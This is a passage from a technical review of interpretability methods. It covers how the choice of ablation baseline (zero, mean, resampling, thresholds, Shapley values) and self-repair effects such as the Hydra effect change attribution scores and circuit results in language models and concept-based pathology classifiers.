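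$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the statement in question and 1 on the partner. Then $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2. The last column of the table gives the logit-ablation score for a linear head when the head weight and pathway weight are both 1.

| Replacement | Value put in | Dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Dataset mean | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
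| Midpoint | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Partner's value | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 3 |

The mean removes less than a third of the difference between the statements, while zero goes well beyond a full reversal and so overstates the neuron's contribution. Zero causes a worse problem on the partner statement, where it reverses the contribution's sign. The neuron's value there is 1, so changing it to 3 gives a score of −2, but changing it to 0 gives a score of +1. On the dose scale, zero is at +2 for this statement, which is past its natural value in the direction away from its partner.

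Doses varied widely in the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested. If the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation has an average dose of about 0, but doses for single pairs reached 5.1 in magnitude. The dose is divided by the contrast between the two statements, so it becomes large when they produce nearly the same value. Most of the measured change then has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. An unbalanced reference set shifts the average. If 80% of its statements are of the same kind as the current one, the average dose is +0.6, which removes only a fifth of the contrast. With resampling from a balanced set, the dose is about equally likely to be +1 (no change) or −1 (a full swap).

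Ahmad and colleagues' evidence supports measuring at one dose and rescaling the result to −1 only between the two natural values. They measured how later components' contributions to the verdict changed with the dose, fitted straight lines through three doses, and predicted the contributions at two others to within a median of 9% of each component's range. Beyond a full reversal, the contributions levelled off, so a score from a zero baseline at −2 can't simply be rescaled to −1.

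A concept embedding is a vector, and the head applies different weights to it for each class. Ahmad and colleagues note that the dose therefore depends on the class as well as on the replacement. In the worked example from the second section, the class weights (1, −0.5) give a contribution of 1.5 for $c^+$ and −0.25 for $c^-$. If these contributions are set to +1 and −1 on the dose scale, the zero vector has a dose of −0.71, about 86% of the way from presence to absence. For another class with weights (−0.5, 1), the contributions are 0 for $c^+$ and 1.25 for $c^-$. The zero vector also contributes 0, so its dose is +1, and replacing a fully present concept with zeros has no effect for this class.

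The scale offers two natural baselines, the midpoint and the partner's value, but both need a matched pair. A concept embedding model could use its positive and negative embeddings as a substitute pair, but the weaknesses of $c^-$ already described would still apply. Ahmad and colleagues tested the scale mainly on a single true-or-false task, and mainly to explain self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation. So far, therefore, only arithmetic supports the scale's usefulness for image concepts, and no experiment does.

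*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weight matrices into small parts and counts a part as unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however far a researcher scales the part down, so no one has to choose a single ablation strength. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains a similar decomposition with random strengths, and also searches for the combination of strengths that changes the output most. Both methods change weights instead of overwriting a concept's value, but a researcher could similarly move a concept gradually from its natural value to a baseline and record the logit along the way.

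This test is demanding, sometimes too demanding. A gradual sweep from absence to presence would mark the same biomarker as important, because the head's output falls to 0 at the halfway point, even though no patient has that intermediate value.

### A baseline at which the model is undecided

A baseline can also be defined by the model's output. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) treat an input as neutral when the model's prediction for it is exactly at the threshold for a decision. If a bank refuses credit whenever the predicted probability of default is above 0.5, an input with a prediction of exactly 0.5 gives the bank no reason to decide either way. Izzo and colleagues use such an input as the baseline for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.

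Many inputs give a prediction of 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule for choosing one. The rule sets every feature that raises the prediction to the same percentile of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers it to the mirrored percentile. For a bank's model, the baseline might be the 40th percentile for debt and the 60th for income. As the percentile for the features that raise the prediction goes from 0 to 100, the baseline moves from the values that lower the prediction most to those that raise it most. If everything varies continuously, the prediction must pass through 0.5 at some point. This argument covers a network with one layer. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues search backwards layer by layer, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

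They tested the neutral baseline on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card customers. As they replaced more features, only the neutral baseline steadily reduced the model's confidence to zero on both kinds of data. Reaching zero was partly guaranteed, because they chose that baseline to produce an undecided prediction. In a second test, they averaged out the highest-ranked features, retrained the model, and measured how much its performance fell. Resampled baselines did best on the artificial data and the neutral baseline on the credit data, so neither was generally better at ranking features.

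Other versions of the idea drop the decision threshold and look for the baseline that makes the model most uncertain across all classes. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) searches for one such input per model by gradient ascent. *Best of both worlds* (2021), which explains predictions through concepts, offers an entropy-maximising baseline for hidden layers as one option, but most of its reported results use a constant image. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) left Izzo and colleagues' baseline out of its experiments because it was defined only for certain architectures.

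*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) seeks a baseline for image classifiers at which both the presence of each concept and the predicted class are uncertain. For each concept, the method learns one direction that detects it in a layer's values and another along which the network writes it. It then moves an image's representation to the point where every detector is at its threshold. Training also adjusts the directions to make the classifier's prediction as uncertain as possible there. The method subtracts the class logit at this baseline from the image's class logit and divides the difference among the concepts.

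For a photograph of a baseball field, the class logit was 19.7 and the baseline logit was 0.0003, so almost the whole logit could be attributed to concepts. The strongest support came from the presence of a batter's box and a baseball stadium and the absence of trains and forest roads. A baseline at the threshold can credit a concept's absence because an absent concept falls below it. In the earlier GFAP example, replacing the activation with 0.5 instead of 0 changes the non-glial score from −0.05 to 0.3 × (0.032 − 0.5) × (−5) = 0.70.

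Uncertain concepts did not align perfectly with uncertain predictions, so Doumanoglou and colleagues had to add a correction to each concept's share. In the baseball photograph, the correction reversed the sign for eight concepts, including sky, wall and train. Most of these differed only slightly between image and baseline. But "train" became one of the strongest supporting concepts because of the correction, not because of what the detectors found in the picture.

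A baseline chosen to make the whole prediction uncertain can change all the concepts together, but a logit-ablation score changes only one component. That component would have to cancel the evidence from all the others to make the prediction uncertain. In the zebra network, when hooves are at 0.8, zebra and horse are equally likely with stripes at 0.56. When hooves are at 0.3, they are equally likely with stripes at 0.46. The neutral value for stripes would therefore depend on the value for hooves. For a single concept, its own threshold is the more sensible choice, although the prediction at that point may be far from uncertain.

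### Which baseline for which question

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the choice of baseline defines what counts as a feature's absence. The same holds inside a network, where "without necrosis" can mean a tumour that has none, a slide nobody has checked for it, or a tumour with an ordinary amount of it. Only the person asking can choose among these meanings. The principles can then help find a baseline value that matches that choice.

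The table applies this to the concept from the second section, which has an activation of 0.8, a pathway weight of 0.5 and a difference of 1.75 between the contributions of presence and absence. The head is linear, and the other activations are invented. For a concept absent from the slide, the first question becomes "What if it were present?", and the baseline is the positive embedding.

| Question | Baseline | Activation put in | Score |
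|---|---|---|---|
| What if the concept were absent? | The negative embedding, or a learned constant if the model has one | 0 | 0.70 |
| What if its presence were unknown? | The concept's frequency among comparable patients; with a nonlinear head, the average logit over values resampled from them | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| How does this slide differ from a typical one? | The mean over a stated reference set, here tumours of the same class | 0.9 | −0.09 |
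| What if the concept were as it is in the other class? | A matched counterfactual, or else the mean or resampled values from that class | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| What if the detector were undecided? | The concept's own threshold | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| How well could the model do without this information, over many slides? | The optimal constant | Fitted to the data | The average loss gap, not a score for one slide |

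## How much do published results change with the baseline?

Changing the baseline could reverse a score's sign in the invented networks of the earlier sections, but we can't tell from invented examples how often this happens in practice. Several studies of language models have run the same experiment with more than one baseline, usually as a check in an appendix. Large drops in accuracy mostly remain when the baseline changes. Comparisons between groups of components are less stable, and one group's advantage of a few points can disappear with a different baseline.

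### Large drops in accuracy

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a language model needs for mathematics. They zeroed random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, and used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to accuracy. They then ablated the top five heads with each baseline. The table gives the average fall in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random samples of the data.

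| Baseline | GSM8K (maths word problems) | Arithmetic | Four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | 36.3 ± 5.9 | 55.4 ± 9.4 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

Either row supports the conclusion that the model needs these heads for mathematics and hardly needs them for anything else. Zeroing the heads lowers the scores on both maths tests by 4 to 5 points more than the other baseline does, which is less than the spread between samples on GSM8K. Some of this difference may come from how the heads were selected, since the regression picked those whose zeroing seemed to do the most harm. In a separate check, knocking out five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, more than the difference between the two baselines.

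*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made a broader comparison, with five language models and six tasks ranging from addition to science exam questions. It studied circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. For each task, the study ablated that task's own circuit and those of the other five tasks, which gave 180 accuracy drops across all the models. The drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 when the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. When they consisted of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the neurons were chosen.

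The 0.97 correlation partly reflects how destructive some of these ablations are. In the two Gemma models, one of the selection methods produced circuits made up almost entirely of neuron blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, these circuits included more than 20 of the model's 26 blocks. Removing that much would probably ruin the model with any baseline, and the results would then agree because accuracy would be near zero either way. The correlation would also be 1 if one baseline doubled every drop in accuracy, but the average drops were similar. Compared with ablating random components of the same kind, ablating a circuit removed an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy with the zero baseline and 59% with the mean baseline.

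*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data, also repeated its tests with zeros. Its main experiments had replaced the outputs of attention heads with their averages on the source language. The heads it had selected as important still mattered when zeroed, and more than its control groups did.

### The same drop, a different comparison

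A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a control, because replacing any part of a network may lower accuracy. The control result can change with the baseline even when the main result doesn't.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, give the clearest example. They tested seven language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the running total that a transformer's layers share) that responded most differently to the two kinds of sentence. They ablated these units and, as a control, a random 1%. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

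| Units replaced | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% selected for the phenomenon | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| A random 1% | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Difference | 5.93 | 2.06 |

The selected units matter 4.5 times as much as random ones when replaced with zeros, but only 1.4 times as much when replaced with averages, although the first row suggests that the baseline makes no difference. Both baselines support the claim that the selected units matter more, but the case for a specialised set of grammar units is much weaker with averages. Bair and colleagues' comparison would be more informative if it included random heads replaced with their averages, because the choice of baseline may change the control more than the result it is meant to support.

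Surprisingly, replacing random units with the mean did more damage than replacing them with zero, even though researchers usually choose the mean as the less damaging option. The image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* showed the same pattern, and the cause may be similar if many of these random units stay near zero except for occasional extreme values.

The specificity results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* moved the other way. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. For circuits of single neurons, the average gap rose from 29.4 points with a zero baseline to 36.1 with a mean baseline under one selection method, and from 26.8 to 30.7 under the other. The mean baselines were computed on altered inputs for the task under test, which may explain the change. Replacing a neuron from another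 task's circuit with this mean keeps the constant part of its value, which the tested task may rely on. Zeroing removes that part too, which adds damage unrelated to the other task.

The change also varied by model. Under the first selection method, switching from zeros to averages moved the gap from 43.5 to 44.1 points in Qwen3-4B and from 19.9 to 32.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's neurons therefore appear more than twice as task-specific as Llama's with zeros, but about 1.4 times as task-specific with averages. All five models keep the same order, but the difference between the largest and smallest gaps shrinks from 23.6 points to 11.9.

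### An advantage of two points

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used three replacement values to investigate a much smaller effect. In their copying task, the input is a sequence such as A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to very common words, and searched five Pythia models (a family of open language models of different sizes) for the connections needed to copy words from each band and from a control mixture.

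Some connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, and others in only one. To test whether the second kind were specialised, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the shared connections, added those specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Specialised connections should raise accuracy more on their own band. The table shows this advantage in percentage points. "Resampled" means the replacement values came from an altered version of the input.

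| Model | Connections kept in the full circuit | Resampled | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

With a resampling baseline, the advantage was statistically significant in every model. With zeros as the baseline, it nearly vanished, and in two models its sign reversed. With averages, it wasn't significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the small advantage was probably a product of resampling rather than a sign of specialisation.

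The figures support this conclusion less firmly than the significance tests suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage with averages was two to four times as large as with resampling, but it was not statistically significant because the results also varied more. With the zero baseline, accuracy in these models fell to near chance, and adding a band's own connections raised it by at most 0.4 points, so an advantage of 2 points was almost impossible.

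Pythia-160m gives the best evidence for their conclusion. With zeros, the extra connections still raised accuracy by 12.7 points, and they helped other bands as much as their own. But they added 30.4 points with resampling. If their advantage on their own band shrank in proportion, it would be only 0.9 points, which is hard to detect with test sets of 225 examples.

The results depend much more on the baseline in the smallest model, Pythia-70m. Adding a band's own connections raised accuracy on that band by 12.2 points with resampling and 11.5 with averages, but lowered it by 11.5 with zeros. A researcher who used only zeros would conclude that these connections interfere with copying. This model was poor at the task to begin with, with only 30% accuracy on the rarest band.

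Bayat Makou and colleagues were more cautious about a second task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are". With resampling, only Pythia-410m had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, which fell to 0.2 points with zeros and about 0 with averages. When they tested the differences between the baselines directly, none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. As they point out, a result can be significant with one baseline and not with another even if the two results don't reliably differ. For logit-ablation scores, the equivalent test would subtract one baseline's score from the other's on each slide and examine those differences.

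### Two groups of heads that look alike

The same caution applies to Park and colleagues, who rejected the mean baseline after a pilot in which ablating "reasoning" heads and original heads lowered a score by about the same amount. In their main results, zeroing heads didn't consistently distinguish such groups either. They zeroed both groups in two models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model and measured the percentage of problems solved.

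| Model and test | Intact | Reasoning heads zeroed | Original heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GPQA | 18.6 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

In the smaller model, the reasoning heads matter more on the two AIME exams, and the original heads matter more on science questions (GPQA) and the easier AMC competition. An AIME year has 30 problems, so the difference in the first row is one problem. In the larger model, zeroing either group raised the AIME 2024 score by 13.3 points.

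### Why some results change more than others

With a linear head, the formula given earlier implies that a concept's zero and mean scores differ by $\alpha\, w\cdot\mu$, where μ is the concept's average vector. The two scores are nearly equal if the average vector is close to zero, or if the head gives it almost no weight for that class. A researcher can calculate this difference before ablating anything, but for a nonlinear head the result is only a rough guide.

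Kryvosheieva and colleagues' seven models fit this pattern. In five of them, average activations were near zero, and the results with the two baselines correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, where average activations were further from zero. These two models probably also explain most of the change in the random control, because the other five received nearly the same replacement values both times and their accuracy should hardly have changed. With the other five nearly unchanged, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-2 XL would each have to lose about 14 more points to raise the seven-model average loss by 4.1 points.

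The effect of the baseline also depends on how many components are replaced at once. If replacing a component with zero instead of its mean shifts a logit by 0.1, doing this to 50 components shifts it by 5 if all the shifts have the same sign, and typically by about 0.7 if the signs are random. Bair and colleagues replaced 5 heads out of 1,024 and found little difference between baselines. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a large difference when they replaced everything outside a circuit, which was 69% to 97% of the connections.

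In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, zeroing only the selected heads gave a consistent result, but keeping those heads and replacing the rest gave more varied results. In one Llama model, keeping only a control group of heads preserved more of the original accuracy on several languages than keeping only the selected heads, although zeroing the control group did much less harm. The study suggests that removing the other heads may have removed interference, or that the model had other ways to do the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* had a related problem when it cut a model down to the parts needed for one task. When it replaced the discarded parts with zeros, it had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

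The share of components replaced can't fully explain the differences. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b have networks of similar size, and their circuits keep 12.3% and 9.1% of the connections. Yet with zeros, extra connections helped Pythia-160m by 12.7 points and Pythia-1b by only 0.1. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) looked for circuits that edit strings of symbols, and found that zero and mean ablation gave closely matching results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. The paper attributes the mismatch to the abnormal internal states that zeros can cause, but this doesn't explain why it appeared for only one kind of operation.

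How researchers choose the components may be part of the explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues built each circuit by removing connections whose replacement with resampled values changed the output very little. The remaining connections therefore work well alongside resampled values, but the search did not select them to work with zeros or averages. Most circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy with resampling, but their accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% with averages. Bair and colleagues' selection similarly favoured zeros. A fairer test would repeat the search with each baseline and compare both the components found and the damage from removing them.

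Changing the baseline matters more when the measured effect is small. A shift of 4 points hardly affects a drop of 40, but it can erase or reverse an advantage of 2. Rankings can also change, because components ranked next to each other often differ by less than the shift. In Li and Janson's comparison, even the two most common baselines differed in how closely their rankings matched those from counterfactual ablation.

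### From accuracy to a concept's logit

Almost all of this evidence concerns the percentage of questions that language models answer correctly. A logit-ablation score measures the change in a logit, so two baselines can produce the same accuracy but different scores. The zebra network from the first section outputs "horse" whether stripes are set to 0 or to their average of 0.3, so the two baselines have the same effect on accuracy. But the stripes score for zebra is 2.7 with the zero baseline and 1.8 with the mean.

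Accuracy over hundreds of questions also hides differences between baselines that cancel out. If one baseline makes the model fail on ten questions and another makes it fail on ten different ones, accuracy drops by the same amount. These differences don't cancel out for a pathologist reading the scores for a single slide.

De Santis and colleagues' test of Visual-TCAV is the closest published check for concepts in image classifiers, but it covered only one concept per class and didn't use logit ablation. Wang and colleagues don't report logit-ablation scores for any baseline.

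ConceptM³oE's score replaces only one concept at a time, which should limit how much results differ between baselines. But the model's LeakyReLU step probably keeps the average of a concept's vector well away from zero, which could increase the differences. In that respect the model is more like GPT-2 XL than like the five language models in which the baselines agreed.

Testing this would take little compute. Ten concepts in four pathways require 40 replacements per slide for each baseline, and every replacement gives the logits for all four classes. For the 199 slides in the main dataset, that is 7,960 runs of a small head per baseline, and no image has to be processed again. A paper that reports the scores with one baseline could easily report them with zero, the mean and the negative embedding, and mark each concept whose score changes sign or rank.

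## When does the score miss or double-count a contribution?

Logit ablation changes one component and leaves the others at their actual values. If one component's effect depends on another, the scores can be far too low or far too high, and no choice of baseline fixes this.

### Two concepts and a logit of 4

Suppose a pathway's head uses two concepts, A and B, and both have an activation of 1. If the head multiplies the larger activation by 4, either concept is enough for a logit of 4. Replacing either one with 0 leaves the logit at 4 because the other is still 1. If the head instead multiplies the smaller activation by 4, it needs both concepts, and replacing either one with 0 lowers the logit from 4 to 0.

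| Head | Score for A | Score for B | Sum of scores | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either concept is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both concepts are needed | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The scores miss the whole contribution in the top row and count it twice in the bottom row. Changing the baseline fixes neither error. If the replacement is any value $b$ between 0 and 1, the scores in the top row are still 0, because the larger of $b$ and 1 is 1. In the bottom row, each score becomes 4(1 − $b$). Replacing both concepts together lowers the logit by the same amount, so the sum of the scores is still double the actual drop.

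A linear head can't produce either result, because the effects of its concepts add up. But redundancy can still mislead a researcher who looks only at the model's decision. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose components add up and whose decision depends on the sign of the total. Suppose the total is 0.5 plus two components, each of which is +1 on one input and −1 on its partner. The totals are 2.5 and −1.5. On the partner input, replacing one component's −1 with +1 raises the total to 0.5 and flips the decision, while replacing it with 0 raises the total only to −0.5. Zeroing either component on the first input doesn't flip the decision either. A researcher might conclude from the swaps that each component controls the decision, but from the zeroing that neither matters. An unchanged decision after an ablation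 therefore doesn't prove that the network repaired anything.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, give the right sum in both cases. The calculation starts with every concept at its baseline and restores the concepts one at a time. Each concept's score is the average amount it adds across all possible orders.

With the head that needs only one concept, the first concept adds 4 and the second adds 0. With the head that needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 4. Averaging over the two possible orders gives A and B 2 each in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the logit with everything intact and the logit with everything at its baseline.

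However, a pathologist who reads scores of "2 and 2" can't tell whether either finding alone would have been enough or the diagnosis needed both. The interaction between the concepts distinguishes these cases. It is the drop in the logit from removing both concepts minus the drops from removing each separately, which is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 when either is enough and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 when both are needed. For a linear head it is 0. The Shapley values and the interaction can be computed from the same four runs of the head.

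The amount of computation doubles with each added concept, because $n$ concepts have $2^n$ combinations. ConceptM³oE has four pathways with ten concepts each, so it would need 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs of a small head per slide, compared with 40 for the ordinary scores. That is about 815,000 runs for all 199 slides, which is still practical. The pathways can be calculated separately if the final logit is the weighted sum of their logits. Treating all 40 concept vectors together would then give the same values but require about a trillion combinations. An exact calculation is impossible for a language model with 1,024 attention heads, so researchers have to sample some of the orders at random.

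Shapley values still need a baseline to replace each concept that the calculation hasn't yet restored. With a linear head, a concept adds the same amount regardless of the order in which concepts are restored, so its Shapley value equals its ordinary score. In the worked example from the second section, switching to the mean baseline would therefore still reverse the sign. With a nonlinear head, Shapley values may even make an unsuitable baseline more harmful, because 638 of the 1,024 combinations replace at least five of the ten concepts, and the head may never have received anything like them.

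### The same concept in four pathways

Wang and colleagues train all four ConceptM³oE pathways on the same concept labels, so the pathways duplicate concepts by design. In the clearest example, every pathway detects GFAP with an AUROC of at least 0.81, so replacing it in one pathway leaves three others that still represent it.

Reporting only one pathway's score can understate the contribution of a concept that acts through several. If GFAP adds 4 to the logit of each of four pathways, and each pathway has a weight of 0.25, the image pathway's score is 1, a quarter of GFAP's total contribution. The four scores together capture the full contribution because the pathways combine only in the weighted sum. This is how the example differs from the similar-looking case where either concept is enough.

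Duplication inside a pathway is a bigger problem, because the residuals of all ten concepts draw on the same internal vector $z$ and can each carry the same diagnostic clue, such as a growth pattern that isn't among the named concepts. Suppose the clue adds a total of 4 to the pathway's logit, spread evenly over the ten residuals. With a linear head and a zero baseline, it adds 0.4 to each concept's score before the pathway weight is applied, so all ten concepts get credit for a clue that none of them represents. If the head is nonlinear and one copy of the clue is enough for the full effect, removing a single copy doesn't change the logit, so none of the ten scores includes the clue.

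### The Hydra effect

In the examples so far, the other components kept their values after the ablation. In a deep network, later layers run again on the altered values and may partly compensate for the ablation. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described it in an early and influential 2023 study of a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

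In one experiment, researchers measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and remeasured the direct contributions of all later layers. They expected an ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less.

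Two changes explained the difference. In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line based on the ablated layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the response.

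McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout, an earlier explanation for self-repair, is therefore not necessary for it.

A backup component that starts raising the logit can have the same effect on a score as an opposing component that stops lowering it. The table uses a component that adds 4 to the logit. The table's last column scales up an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

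| | A backup takes over | An opponent relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Later component before the ablation | 0 | −2.8 |
| Logit before | 4 | 1.2 |
| Later component after the ablation | 2.8 | 0 |
| Logit after | 2.8 | 0 |
| Measured fall | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In both columns, the component's direct effect is 4 and its total effect is 1.2. The columns differ in what the later component contributed before the ablation.

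### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested only factual prompts, so it was unclear whether smaller ablations on ordinary text would produce the same response. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of language models, on up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. They found self-repair in many of the later heads, but it was usually incomplete.

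Self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head raised the correct answer's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every score by a fixed factor.

Some of the repair comes from normalization, the step where a transformer divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left, even if no later attention head or neuron responds. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and normalization enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization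 offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

A less disruptive baseline can reduce this part of self-repair, but none of the three tested removed it. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its largest direct effect, the enlargement occurred 100% of the time with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Another head had only normalization after it, and zero-ablating that head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had supported it.

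Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that did much of the repair. Most of them lowered the correct answer's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. These neurons varied by prompt, and for one head, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

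### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

A researcher could look for heads that take over only after an ablation by ablating the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this in GPT-2 small, using the earlier sentences about Mary and John. Previous research had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups. Removing the three main heads reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Separate scores therefore miss much of the heads' contribution, as they did in the example of the head that needs only one of two concepts.

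Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already ablated. It ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example where either concept is enough, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 4 once A is removed. This growth of 4 equals the interaction between the two. When both concepts are needed, B's effect shrinks from 4 to 0, and an irrelevant concept has no effect either time. Gong and colleagues use the squared change in the whole output instead of a single logit, but the comparison is the same.

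The reported AUC (the same measure as AUROC) shows how well each ranking separates the backups from the other heads. Ordinary single ablation had an AUC of 0.60, barely better than chance, and conditional co-ablation had 0.94. The best of the other methods that use only the intact model reached 0.67. Conditional co-ablation still ranked some other heads above backups. With only 8 backups among 141 candidates, its average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.56.

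Two checks suggest that the method finds more than general damage. Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them hurt the model about as much as removing the main heads, and the AUC fell to 0.40 on average. They also removed the main heads while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead, so the top-ranked heads were doing much of the repair.

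The method requires the researcher to already know which components to remove first. It also worked less well on other tasks and groups of heads. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

With ten concepts in a small head, a researcher can test every pair without first knowing the main concepts. That means 45 pairs per pathway, or 180 per slide for ConceptM³oE. These tests would reveal any two concepts that can replace each other, but they could miss a group of three interchangeable concepts, because removing any two would leave one that is enough on its own.

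### Opposition before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that later units already respond to the signal in the intact model, and that weakening the signal changes their response in proportion. In their account, ablation doesn't switch on a backup. Their evidence comes from the true-or-false task and the dose scale described earlier, where +1 is a neuron's natural value and −1 is its value for the opposite statement.

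In each of four language models, they first found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The straight lines mentioned earlier relate the dose given to these neurons to the contributions of later units. A unit's contribution $E_r$ is how much the correct verdict's lead falls when the unit takes its value from the opposite statement. Between doses of +1 and −1, most units followed what Ahmad and colleagues call an "affine law":

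$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose given to the core neurons, $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.40. The neuron therefore lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and hardly at all at full reversal. A researcher who compared only the intact model with full reversal would see a gain of about 0.8 and might call it repair, but along the line, the neuron's opposition to the correct verdict fades with the signal.

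Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes "counterweights" and the 16 with positive slopes "relays". The model's weights partly predicted the size of the slope without any ablation. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the slope and a measure of how directly the weights connect the unit to the core neurons ranged from 0.55 to 0.82.

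Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's results might suggest. A plausible reason, they say, is that their intervention swaps in a value from another statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the running total, whereas deleting a component usually does.

The claim that self-repair has a single mechanism goes beyond the evidence, which comes mainly from one task. The 81 units are also not a random sample, since Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. The ratio of counterweights to relays could be very different among other units. The lines predict accurately, which supports a smooth response but doesn't rule out a slightly curved one.

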